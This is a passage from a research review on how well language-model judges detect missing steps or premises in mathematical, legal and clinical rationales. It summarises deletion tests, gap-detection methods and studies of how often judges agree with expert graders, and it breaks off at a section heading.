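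So the code can prove the theorem by a somewhat different route, and a gap in a paper could remain even after a formalizer has found a way around it. The code is 13 million lines long, so a person who wants to follow the reasoning still needs the written version.

### Mixing programs and judges

Most reasoning outside mathematics has no library like Lean's to build on. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, published in June, formalize only the parts that a program can check and leave the rest to a language model. Their system rewrites a rationale as a list of steps, each with its premises and one of four types:

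| Type of step | What it does | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Assume | Takes a premise from the context | Language model |
| Compute | Calculates a value | Program, by running the calculation |
| Deduce | Draws an inference | Language model, which sees only the premises, the rule and the claim |
| Conclude | States the answer | Language model, using the context and all earlier claims |

The program also checks that no step cites a later one, and it tests any constraint it can run as code, such as a rule that a robot must never enter a forbidden square. The last row matters for sufficiency because every earlier step in a rationale can be correct even if the rationale never reaches its answer.

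In the warranty case, the program can add two years to March 2023 but can't compare the result with the repair date, because that variable has no value. The failed comparison reveals a missing number that a judge could assume without noticing. This protection is lost if the translator writes the comparison as a deduction, because a language model checks deductions.

Zhong and colleagues also guard against invented premises. One model extracts the facts, assumptions and constraints from the question before seeing the rationale, so it can't adjust them to suit the reasoning. But the next stage partly undoes this, because its prompt has the translator add any further assumption that the rationale mentions or *relies on*, and the later check tests only whether assumptions are consistent with the context. An assumption such as "The repair took place after March 2025" would pass. A test of sufficiency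 would be safer if it listed such additions separately and counted them as possible gaps.

How much the program can check depends on the subject. It handled 80.7% of the checks on calculations in AIME competition problems, but only 2.8% in CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the mechanical checks with checks by a language model, final accuracy after repairs fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on AIME, a difference of only two problems out of 30, and from 69.4% to 67.9% on CLUTRR.

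They also tested the checker alone, on solutions to grade-school math problems from ProcessBench. With Qwen3-Next-80B as its language model, it caught 90.3% of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 11.4% of the sound ones. ProcessBench covers errors of any kind, so the detection rate for missing premises could be quite different.

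## Whether judges notice when steps are removed

Unlike ProcessBench, the deletion test looks at gaps alone. A researcher:

1. takes a complete rationale
2. deletes one or more steps and records which ones
3. gives the judge the shortened text without mentioning the deletion
4. compares the judge's score with its score for the full text.

In the five-step version of the warranty reply, for example, the researcher could delete the repair date. A good judge would pass the full reply and flag the shortened one. The researcher made the gap, so no expert has to find it. Flagging the full reply would count as a false alarm. Google DeepMind checked its coverage score this way but reported only averages.

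### Deleting up to 70% of the middle

The most detailed test of this kind on mathematical reasoning is *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, March 2026). It uses PRM800K, a dataset in which people labeled each step of model-written solutions to competition-style problems. Mittal and Arike kept 450 solutions in which every step had been marked correct and useful. They then randomly deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps between 30% and 90% of the way through each solution, leaving the beginning and the end, where the answer usually appears, intact. The median solution had 13 steps, 8 of them in that stretch, so the four levels delete 1, 3, 4 and 6 steps, and even the highest leaves 7 of the 13.

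Three judges from 2025 scored the shortened solutions for coverage on a scale from 0 to 4. Mittal and Arike got reference scores by having GPT-4.1 score the same shortened solutions while also showing it the original solution and the deleted steps.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
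| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

The judges' scores fell as more steps were removed, but by far too little. When 70% of the middle steps were removed, each judge still gave at least 57% of the solutions a 3 or a 4, so a developer who accepted any solution with a score of 3 or higher would accept most of these incomplete ones.

The judges were also poor at telling which solutions the deletions had damaged most. Among solutions missing a similar share of steps, the rank correlation between a judge's scores and the reference was never above 0.33. For DeepSeek-V3.1 at the 10% level, it was about zero because 95% of its scores were a perfect 4. Correlations across all four levels would probably be higher, since the solutions would differ more in the share of steps they had lost.

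The same judges were much better at detecting wrong steps than missing ones. A language model rewrote one step in each solution so that it no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". In one experiment, the judges saw the solution only up to that step and judged whether it followed. In another, they read the whole solution and had to locate any error.

| Judge | Flags the illogical step | Flags the original step | Reports an error in the altered solution | Reports an error in the intact solution |
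|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

Judges seem to find bad steps more easily than missing ones, but part of the difference may come from the length of the text. Coverage scoring requires a judge to read a whole solution, and judges raised false alarms about errors in whole solutions 40% to 55% of the time. A fairer comparison would show the judge the first step after a deletion and ask whether it follows from what remains.

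### Objections to the test

A language model wrote the reference scores, and no human checked them. With 70% of the middle deleted, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 2.17 when it could see the deleted steps and 2.95 when it couldn't. It may have overlooked gaps that it could recognize when they were pointed out. It may also have deducted points because the prompt listed deletions, whether or not they mattered. To address the concern that the reference scores favor GPT-4.1 as a judge, Mittal and Arike note that o4-mini's average was closer to the reference at every level.

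The second objection is that a reader may be able to restore a deleted step at once. Suppose a solution reads "12 × 2 = 24, 5 × 3 = 15, 24 + 15 = 39". If the first calculation is deleted, the 24 still appears in the last one, and anyone who has read the question can see where it came from. A judge that passes this solution may just be applying a lenient standard. The proof-checking prompt in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) explicitly limits gaps to cases where the proof depends on the step and a competent reader couldn't supply the justification by standard methods.

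The PRM800K labels show that each step is correct and advances the solution, but not that the solution needs it, so some deletions may not matter. The labels also don't show that the original solution was complete, so some of the "full" texts may already have had gaps. A deletion test could grade the deletions first and keep only the damaging ones, preferably after a human check. *Learning What to Learn* (2026) grades deletions to select training data, using a prompt that scores how much deleting a step weakens the remaining chain's support for the answer.

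Mittal and Arike also used a single prompt for each task. A different prompt, or a finer scale than 0 to 4, might have separated the solutions better. All three judges are now old models.

### Newer judges and another kind of text

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, October 2026) reports a smaller deletion test. The judges read solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and decided whether the answer followed. Each solution was intact, missing a required calculation, or given an extra, invented fact.

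| Judge | Flags intact solutions | Flags solutions missing a step | Flags solutions with an invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges therefore passed 78% to 99% of the solutions with a missing step. Many of those passes may be fair, as Madiraju acknowledges, because the judges were asked whether the answer followed, not whether every step was present. The last row is the most informative because the largest judge flagged six times as many invented facts as missing steps, which shows that it could reject a solution. The Qwen2.5-3B row means very little because that model replied "valid" to almost everything.

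All four judges are small, and the Qwen models date from 2024, so these results can't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

Clinical notes allow a cleaner test, because a judge can't infer a fact such as a drug allergy from the rest of the note. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built notes from transcripts of medical consultations and made one change to each, removing a fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, from 293 notes and adding or altering something in 202. The judge saw both the transcript and the note. This tests whether a note records what was said, not whether a rationale supports an answer, but the judge has a similar task of spotting what is missing.

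Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of a judge based on one GPT-family model. They measured how often it scored a flawed note below the correct version, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. A Gemini-family judge did better on omissions with one of two prompts (0.68), but it also did worse on omissions than on added or altered content.

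The best of the eight versions scored 0.69 when the fact was missing entirely, but only 0.53 when it still appeared elsewhere in the note. A step removed from a mathematical solution usually leaves this kind of trace, because later steps use its result, as with the 24 above. Gaps in derivations may therefore be especially hard to notice.

### Why judges fill gaps

A judge that passes an incomplete rationale may have supplied the missing premise itself, which is gap-filling in the strict sense, or it may never have checked whether a premise was missing. The published explanations cover both possibilities.

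Judges may miss removed steps because they mistake fluency for completeness. Mittal and Arike suspect this of DeepSeek-V3.1, since a solution with a few steps missing still reads coherently. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, April 2026) provides the best evidence that fluent reasoning sways judges. It reports how often judges accepted answers to factual questions with and without the reasoning behind them.

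DeepSeek-V3.1 got 53.6% of its answers wrong. GPT-4o accepted 17% of these wrong answers when given only the answers, and 87% when also given the reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 12% to 63%. But when the reasoning came from the much weaker Qwen3-8B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer wrong answers with the reasoning than without it, while Qwen3-8B accepted many more when judging its own work.

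Tu and colleagues then disrupted the flow of the reasoning by adding four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. This removed nothing from the argument, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the start, and to 39.2% when they came at the end. How well a text reads evidently affects the verdict, although a judge could reasonably take irrelevant remarks as a sign of a careless author.

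The judges in these experiments assessed whether an answer was correct, not whether its rationale was sufficient, and they had to decide without reasoning first. Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because judges still pass texts that random deletions have made less fluent. Fox and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that a judge can object to an added sentence but has no text to object to when a sentence is removed. They cite AbsenceBench, an earlier benchmark in which models found missing text more easily when placeholders marked where it had been.

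Another explanation is that the judge solves the problem itself and mistakes its own reasoning for the rationale's. Models can restore missing steps. Madiraju deleted one intermediate value from a chain of thought and had Gemma-4-E2B continue. The model still reached the right answer in 42% of cases when the value came early in the chain, 78% when it came in the middle and 98% when it came late. For factual questions, a judge can also draw on memory, which is why Jain and Garimella discarded every question that GPT-4o could answer without the passage.

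But a judge's ability to fill a gap doesn't show that it filled one. The clearest direct example of judges doing so is in *LogicGraph*, where they passed a step that was missing its rule. If judges missed gaps mainly because they solved the problem themselves, stronger judges should miss more, but Madiraju's results show no consistent trend. The larger Gemma model missed more gaps than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen model missed fewer.

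Seeing the answer may also lead a judge to fill gaps without noticing, but the evidence is indirect. Madiraju took problems that lacked a necessary fact and attached an invented premise to the question. When the premise was useless ("Given that Jones was born in Ohio"), a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise supplied a price of $3, the same model multiplied it by 14 and answered $42 without comment. Across four models, a usable premise reduced the rate of such objections by 8 to 30 percentage points. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since it is reasonable to accept a premise stated in the question. But it suggests that models look for gaps mainly when they can't otherwise continue, and a stated answer may let a judge continue. A direct test would give judges the same shortened solutions with and without the final answer, but *C²-Faith* kept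 the ending in every case.

Finally, a model may detect a gap and continue anyway. Fan and colleagues deleted a necessary number from each of 582 grade-school problems, then asked models to solve them.

| Model | Suspected the problem was unsolvable | Declined to answer or asked for the missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 16.5% |
| s1.1-32B | 100% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.3% | 24.6% |

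DeepSeek-R1 typically expressed suspicion around the second step of its reasoning, then continued for thousands of words, rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, declined 46.9% of the problems. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and a model that has to answer is under more pressure to guess than a judge is, so current judges may behave differently. But the Thai bar exam judges described earlier did something similar when they named the missing statute and still gave high marks. A judge's explanation may therefore mention a gap that isn't reflected in its verdict, and developers can easily check for this.

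### Naming the gap before ruling

If an omission gives a judge nothing to react to, one remedy is to make it say what might be missing and then look for that. Jain and Garimella's method, identify-then-verify, does this for questions about a passage:

1. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, states five times what information is missing.
2. A program picks the statement most similar in meaning to the others.
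3. GPT-4o searches the passage for that information. If it finds the information, the passage counts as sufficient, and otherwise as insufficient.

For the warranty reply, most of the five statements would presumably name the repair date, and GPT-4o would fail to find it. Repeating the first step matters because single runs are unreliable. Given a report that Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million because of a tour, one run judged that there was enough information to say what the tour earned, and another judged that there wasn't.

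The table compares the accuracy of this method with that of a direct verdict from GPT-4o.

| Dataset | Direct verdict | Identify-then-verify | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 63.9% | 78.8% | +14.9 |
| MuSiQue-Full | 59.5% | 72.1% | +12.6 |
| QA2 | 67.9% | 78.5% | +10.5 |
| Reddit | 59.5% | 69.7% | +10.2 |
| MuSiQue-Ans | 64.9% | 71.9% | +7.0 |
| Yelp | 61.8% | 68.5% | +6.7 |
| BanditQA | 80.7% | 83.3% | +2.7 |
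| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 87.8% | 89.3% | +1.6 |
| HotpotQA | 84.0% | 85.2% | +1.3 |
| SQuAD v2 | 82.9% | 69.5% | −13.4 |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 57.6% | −20.5 |

The method helps most where a reader must combine several facts or draw an inference, and it helps little where the question asks for facts the passage states outright. Some of the datasets are small, and the gain on Yelp amounts to about 11 questions.

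Both losses occur because the verifier is lenient, as in the earlier example of the Victorian rail lines. With a strict verifier, accuracy on SQuAD v2 rose to 84.1%, slightly higher than with the direct verdict, and accuracy on FaithEval recovered too. But Jain and Garimella introduced the strict setting after analyzing these errors and reported it only for these two datasets. A strict verifier might well reduce the gains on the others. Anyone using the method has to decide how strict the verifier should be before seeing the results.

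**Reasoning backward** from the answer is a more systematic way to find what may be missing. *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has a model identify what the question asks for, list everything needed to work it out, and mark each item as available, derivable or missing. For example, if John buys some apples and gives 3 to Mary, working out how many he had at first requires the number he gave away, which is available, and the number he has left, which is missing.

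With this method, GPT-5 detected 30 of 39 incomplete competition problems, up from 24, and wrongly flagged 1 of 62 complete ones, down from 4. It had less room to improve on grade-school problems, where it detected 49 of 52 incomplete ones, up from 47. GPT-3.5, a much older model, went from 16 of 52 to 43, but still wrongly flagged over a third of the complete problems. The method uses about 2.3 times as much text as ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It sometimes flags a value as missing when the problem implies it, and it can fail to track a requirement that depends on a long series of others.

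Fox and colleagues found that the same idea works for clinical notes. Their pipeline lists the facts in the transcript without using the note, then checks the note for each one. Describing the same procedure in a single prompt also worked.

| Method | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10, asked once | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Score from 0 to 10, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
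| Yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Pipeline that lists facts and checks each | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists facts and checks each | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The last two methods are clearly better, but both still miss most omissions. Fox and colleagues also chose their cut-offs after seeing the data, and the last prompt needed room to reason, which the plain judges didn't have. (The lead author works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems.)

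A clinical note can be checked against a list drawn from its transcript, but a rationale usually has no such source, so the judge must work out what the answer requires. It may then flag a sound proof for omitting a step that only the judge's own proof needs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a method that stays closer to the author's argument. It expands each step into a more detailed derivation of the same claim along the same route, and flags a possible gap if it finds no valid expansion. A capable model may still fill in a gap that the intended reader couldn't, so a test of sufficiency would also have to examine how much the expansion added.

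### Simpler prompts and more judges

Telling a model to check for problems gives mixed results. When Fox and colleagues added an instruction to report omissions to one judge's prompt, detection rose from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. But an automated search for better wording produced no gain that carried over to new notes. Madiraju had Gemma-4-E2B label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and its rate of correctly rejecting contradictory ones fell from 30% to 5%. Madiraju tested one prompt on one small model, so the result shows only that such instructions can make performance worse.

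Asking the same judge several times helps little if it usually misses the gap, as the eightfold scoring above shows. Different judges might miss different gaps. Mittal and Arike estimate that combining their three judges could raise detection above 98%, but that figure is for illogical steps, not missing ones, and it doesn't account for false alarms. If the combination flags a step whenever any judge does, and the judges' false alarms are independent, it will flag about 44% of sound steps. Requiring two of the three to agree would reduce that to about 7%, but would also lower detection.

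The case for combining judges is even weaker for missing steps. All three judges overrated completeness at every level of deletion, so the average of their scores would also be too high.

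## Agreement with experts in mathematics, science and law

Researchers know what is missing from a rationale when they have deleted a step themselves, but not when the gap occurs naturally. For natural gaps, they compare the judge's verdicts with those of experts who have read the same text. Most of these comparisons use mathematical proofs.

A proof is a rationale for a theorem, but proof grading is indirect evidence about sufficiency. A proof fails if it has a serious gap, but also if it contains an error, even when nothing is missing. The results may also overstate how well judges find gaps. In Mittal and Arike's experiments, judges found illogical steps much more easily than missing ones, so a judge could agree with experts about most bad proofs and still overlook many gaps.

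The pass mark matters too. Gonzalez and colleagues pass a proof that scores at least 0.9 out of 1. A proof with one small oversight, such as an unexplained fact or an omitted edge case, scores 0.9 and passes, while a proof with one small error scores 0.75 and fails.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues focused more on gaps in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026). They added flaws to reference solutions for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions. Of the 71 flaws, 33 were logical gaps or incomplete justifications. The rest were misapplied theorems, conceptual errors and calculation mistakes.

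### How often experts agree with each other

Experts don't always agree on whether a proof is correct. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of double-graded proofs. Its 13 graders had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect, following guidelines on what a correct proof may omit.

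Two people graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each grader is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives an error rate of about 5% per grader. The true rate could be higher, because a subtle gap may fool both graders into agreeing on the wrong verdict. About 43% of the corpus is correct, so 90.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.80.

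Agreement is harder to reach on a finer scale. Ospanov and colleagues had two experts mark each solution from 0 to 7, as at the Olympiad. The experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and came within one mark of each other on 85%. The study's main measure is **quadratic weighted kappa**, a version of kappa for scales:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Oᵢⱼ is how often one rater gives mark i and the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. The weight is the square of the difference between the marks, so a disagreement of four marks counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one. Agreement between the two experts was 0.76.

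Experts also disagree about graduate-level proofs. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three experienced graders assessed five models' proofs for 11 problems in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. The models answered each problem twice, once normally and once after being told to reason step by step. The graders' average kappa was 0.68 for the normal answers and 0.61 for the step-by-step ones, but kappa for individual pairs of graders ranged from 0.48 to 0.83.

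### How close judges come

The oldest result is the most favorable to judges. Dekoninck and colleagues tested judges on 292 proofs from their corpus, 36% of them correct. GPT-5 (August 2025) agreed with the human grader on 89.3% of the proofs, or 90.8% by majority vote over five attempts, which is about as often as two graders agree with each other. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) agreed on only 61.4%, less than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof.

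Partway through the project, the graders began to see a list of possible problems with each proof, written by the model o4-mini, which may have made them more likely to agree with models. Dekoninck and colleagues found that o4-mini's agreement with the graders did not change significantly after the lists appeared. A clearer limitation is that the 292 proofs mostly concern high-school competition problems. On 560 solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, GPT-5's agreement fell to 83.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 85.4% to 70.9%.

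Gonzalez and colleagues tested judges on more advanced mathematics. Five models attempted 272 university problems in ten subjects, producing more than 1,300 proofs. The 48 expert graders had at least taken doctoral-level courses, and each graded only in areas where they had published. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The work took over 1,000 hours.

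The table compares their verdicts with those of seven judges, all released between late 2024 and late 2025. The detection rate here is the share of proofs the experts failed that the judge also failed, whether for a gap or an error. The kappas are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Agreement | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 81.6% | 65.6% | 11.0% | 0.57 |
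| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.7% | 58.9% | 7.7% | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5% | 58.5% | 7.9% | 0.55 |
| Grok 4 | 80.6% | 60.6% | 10.1% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.9% | 64.9% | 16.1% | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 76.9% | 40.5% | 6.3% | 0.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.9% | 27.9% | 3.4% | 0.31 |

Even the best judge passed about a third of the proofs that the experts failed. The judges also differ more than the agreement column suggests. Their agreement scores span only seven points, but GPT-5.2 Pro detected more than twice as many bad proofs as Llama 4 Maverick.

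These figures come from runs in which the judges used the stricter course standard and the experts used the expert standard. When both used the expert standard, the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. The experts' average score was 0.795. The models' averages were higher, by 0.035 for GPT-5.2 Pro, 0.060 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.083 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.106 for Llama 4 Maverick.

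A judge's pass rate can match the experts' even when it often disagrees with them about which proofs are good. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', and Gonzalez and colleagues call this the best alignment. But DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed, and these mistakes largely cancel out in the total.

On the Olympiad solutions, no judge matched the experts' weighted kappa of 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models, using both a single mark from each and the average or majority of 16 attempts. The best result from these methods was 0.69, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a reasoning model released in April 2026. It had the reference solution and the marking scheme, and its mark was the average of 16 attempts. With neither document, the best result was 0.53. With only 48 solutions, small differences between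 judges mean little, but the gap between 0.76 and 0.53 is substantial.

The judge in *GTBench* was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which also saw a reference proof. Its average kappa with the three experts was 0.57 for the step-by-step answers, close to the experts' 0.61 with each other, and 0.50 for the normal answers, well below the experts' 0.68. Each comparison covers only 55 proofs, so it is unclear whether the step-by-step instruction made any difference.

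GPT-4o did far worse on the Olympiad solutions, where its weighted kappa was about 0.06 and its marks averaged three points too high. This is most likely because the graph-theory proofs were easier to tell apart. The experts passed 81% of GPT-5's normal answers and at most 21% of any other model's. The Olympiad solutions started out correct and often contained a single subtle flaw. A judge that separates strong proofs from weak ones may therefore still miss one gap in an otherwise good proof.

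### Where judges and experts part ways

Judges score proofs higher than experts do in some subjects and lower in others. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct an object or count cases, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. DeepSeek-V3's largest overestimate in any subject was 0.20, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.18. In complex analysis, where experts accept many standard steps without explanation, Grok 4's average score was 0.15 below the experts' and DeepSeek-V3's was 0.14 below. A developer who checks a judge in only one subject could find it too lenient and miss that it is too strict in another.

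In one case that Gonzalez and colleagues describe, a proof was insufficient because it left out a premise. The problem concerned the dual of a graph drawn in the plane, which is a second graph with one vertex for each region of the drawing. The required correspondence between the two graphs holds only if the original is connected. The proof never stated this assumption, and the expert gave it 0.5. A Claude model gave it 0.9, a passing score, with praise for the construction and no mention of connectedness.

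Other overgenerous scores went to responses that contained no reasoning. Some models failed to answer and returned only the problem statement followed by an error message. The experts gave these responses 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave several of them 0.25 or 0.5, with restating the problem or formatting as the only stated reason for credit. These scores are below the pass mark, but a developer who used the same judge with a cut-off of 0.5 would accept the responses that scored 0.5.

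The prompt may have contributed, because it required the judges to give a score before justifying it. However, Gonzalez and colleagues also ran versions in which judges could write a critique first. Those judges often identified a serious flaw but still gave a passing or overly generous score, much like the Thai bar exam judges who named the missing statute.

Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick also tended to give higher scores to proofs dense with mathematical notation, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16, while GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency. These correlations are small and don't control for proof quality.

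Length can have the opposite effect. When Nader and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to reason step by step, its proofs averaged 7,611 words, compared with 310 for GPT-5. GPT-4o rejected all the long proofs, but the experts accepted 18% of them. The experts also had trouble finding the main argument, so some of the disagreement may come from their errors.

Experts and judges can also agree that a proof fails but disagree about why. Nader and colleagues asked both to classify each failure, using categories that included incomplete reasoning and faulty execution of a correct method. On a problem about odd cycles, both mostly chose incomplete reasoning, because the models writing the proofs identified the right lemma but didn't finish constructing the four cycles they needed. On a problem about long paths, the experts mostly chose faulty execution, while GPT-4o mostly chose incomplete reasoning.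 A high kappa on pass or fail therefore doesn't show that a judge can distinguish a gap from an error, and a writer who relies on the judge's explanation may try to fix the wrong thing.

### Law, and the lack of evidence in science

In law, experts have rated sufficiency itself. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* compares a language model's verdicts with an expert's on whether passages from European human-rights cases provide enough evidence. The two reached only fair agreement over 30 documents, which usually means a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4. This estimate is very uncertain because the sample is so small. If the verdicts are split about evenly, a kappa of 0.3 on 30 documents is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.6.

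A legal passage usually supports an outcome without entailing it, so two careful readers can agree on what it says and disagree on whether it is enough. Low agreement with legal experts therefore need not mean that the judge misunderstands the text. The Thai bar examiners were so divided over the missing statute that no judge could have agreed with all of them.

No study in natural science, engineering or software seems to have had experts rate whether a written rationale is sufficient for its answer. Software developers can test whether a program works, but a passing test doesn't show that the explanation of the program is complete. Results from mathematics may not carry over to these fields. An engineering rationale, for example, may rest on a measurement or a safety margin, so a reader has to decide whether the support is strong enough as well as whether a step is missing.

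### What raises agreement

A reference solution gives the judge one complete argument, and a marking scheme lists how much each part is worth. The evidence on whether they help is mixed. Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight judges the official solution along with the proof. Agreement with the graders changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

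Ospanov and colleagues gave their judges the reference solution and the marking scheme together. The table shows results for ten of these judges, using the majority of 16 attempts. The last two columns show how far each judge's average mark, out of 7, was above or below the experts'.

| Judge | Weighted kappa with both | Weighted kappa with neither | Marks too high or low with both | Marks too high or low with neither |
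|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking version | 0.65 | 0.49 | +0.10 | −1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.38 | +0.63 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking version | 0.63 | 0.42 | −0.54 | −1.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | +0.98 | −0.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.51 | +1.35 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.33 | +1.38 | +1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.46 | +1.81 | −0.31 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | +2.15 | −1.00 |
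| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.25 | +3.04 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 | +3.06 | +0.79 |

The extra material clearly helped the top four judges, but four others agreed with the experts less with it. It also led nine of the ten to give higher marks. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a marking scheme leads weaker judges to award most of the points on each line because they find text that looks like what the line describes. Their test may exaggerate this problem, because each flawed solution began as the reference solution and still resembles it. A student's own proof would probably resemble the reference less, giving the judge fewer superficial matches to reward.

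A stricter rubric was not necessarily more useful, since it mostly made the judges reject more proofs, both good and bad. When Gonzalez and colleagues switched GPT-5.2 Pro from the expert rubric to the stricter course rubric, its detection rate rose from 62.0% to 65.6%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from about 9% to 11.0%. Both rates also rose for DeepSeek-V3.

Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that judges largely ignore specific instructions and that better prompts offer diminishing returns. Their test does not support conclusions this strong. The experts used the other rubric, so a judge that followed the course rubric perfectly would reject some proofs the experts had passed, and its measured agreement with them would fall. Both rubrics were also detailed and specific to each problem. A fair test of whether specific rubrics help would compare one with a general instruction and have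 experts and judges use the same standard.

More capable models usually agree with experts more, and reasoning before the verdict seems to help a great deal. With the reference and marking scheme, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached a weighted kappa of 0.65 with thinking but only 0.29 without it. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, was an exception, agreeing with the experts less than the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in both conditions. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so current judges may well do better.

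**Repeated attempts.** A majority vote helps slightly. It added 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5 in *The Open Proof Corpus*. Ospanov and colleagues got larger gains with a method called MABGrader, in which the judge first writes a defense of every possible mark from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly picks one of these defenses and rates how fair it is. At each round *t*, it picks the mark *g* with the highest value of

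μ_g + c√(2 ln t / N_g)

Here μ_g is the average fairness rating for that mark so far, N_g is how often the judge has picked it, and c sets how much to favor marks the judge has rarely examined. The method therefore examines plausible marks most often without ruling out the others too early. Compared with a majority vote, it raised weighted kappa from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, but barely changed it for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which most rationales outside exams don't have.

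**Training on expert verdicts.** Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small model, R1-Qwen3-8B, on 1,733 graded proofs. Its agreement with the graders rose from 70.7% to 83.8%, about the same as o4-mini's. On the Putnam problems, which were almost entirely absent from its training, agreement rose only from 72.1% to 75.0%. Most of the improvement seems to depend on the new proofs resembling the ones it was trained on.

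Dekoninck and colleagues tested four models as both writers and judges of proofs, and three were least accurate when judging their own. OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of the proofs by the other three. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no favoritism toward models from the same company, with scores at most 0.03 higher after controlling for the quality of the proof. Models may therefore misjudge their own proofs more because they overlook the same gaps they missed when writing than because they favor a familiar style.

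## Agreement with clinicians

Clinical rationales, like legal ones, usually support a conclusion without entailing it, which leaves room for experts to disagree. Another complication is that clinical studies check three different properties under names such as "complete" and "sufficient". The dosing advice from earlier ("Creatinine clearance is 25 mL/min, so halve the dose") could fail any of these checks:

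| What the study checks | How the dosing advice could fail |
|---|---|
| Whether the rationale supports its conclusion | It doesn't give the label's rule, which connects 25 with half |
| Whether the patient information supports any conclusion | Nobody recorded the current dose, so no advice to change it is safe |
| Whether the answer omits something the patient needs | It doesn't tell the patient to have another kidney test |

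Only the first matches this report's definition of sufficiency, and it is the least studied. *Critique of impure reason*, a 2025 review of how medical language models reason, reports that methods for evaluating the rationale itself are relatively scarce. Most comparisons of judges with clinicians concern other properties.

### Omissions in answers to patients

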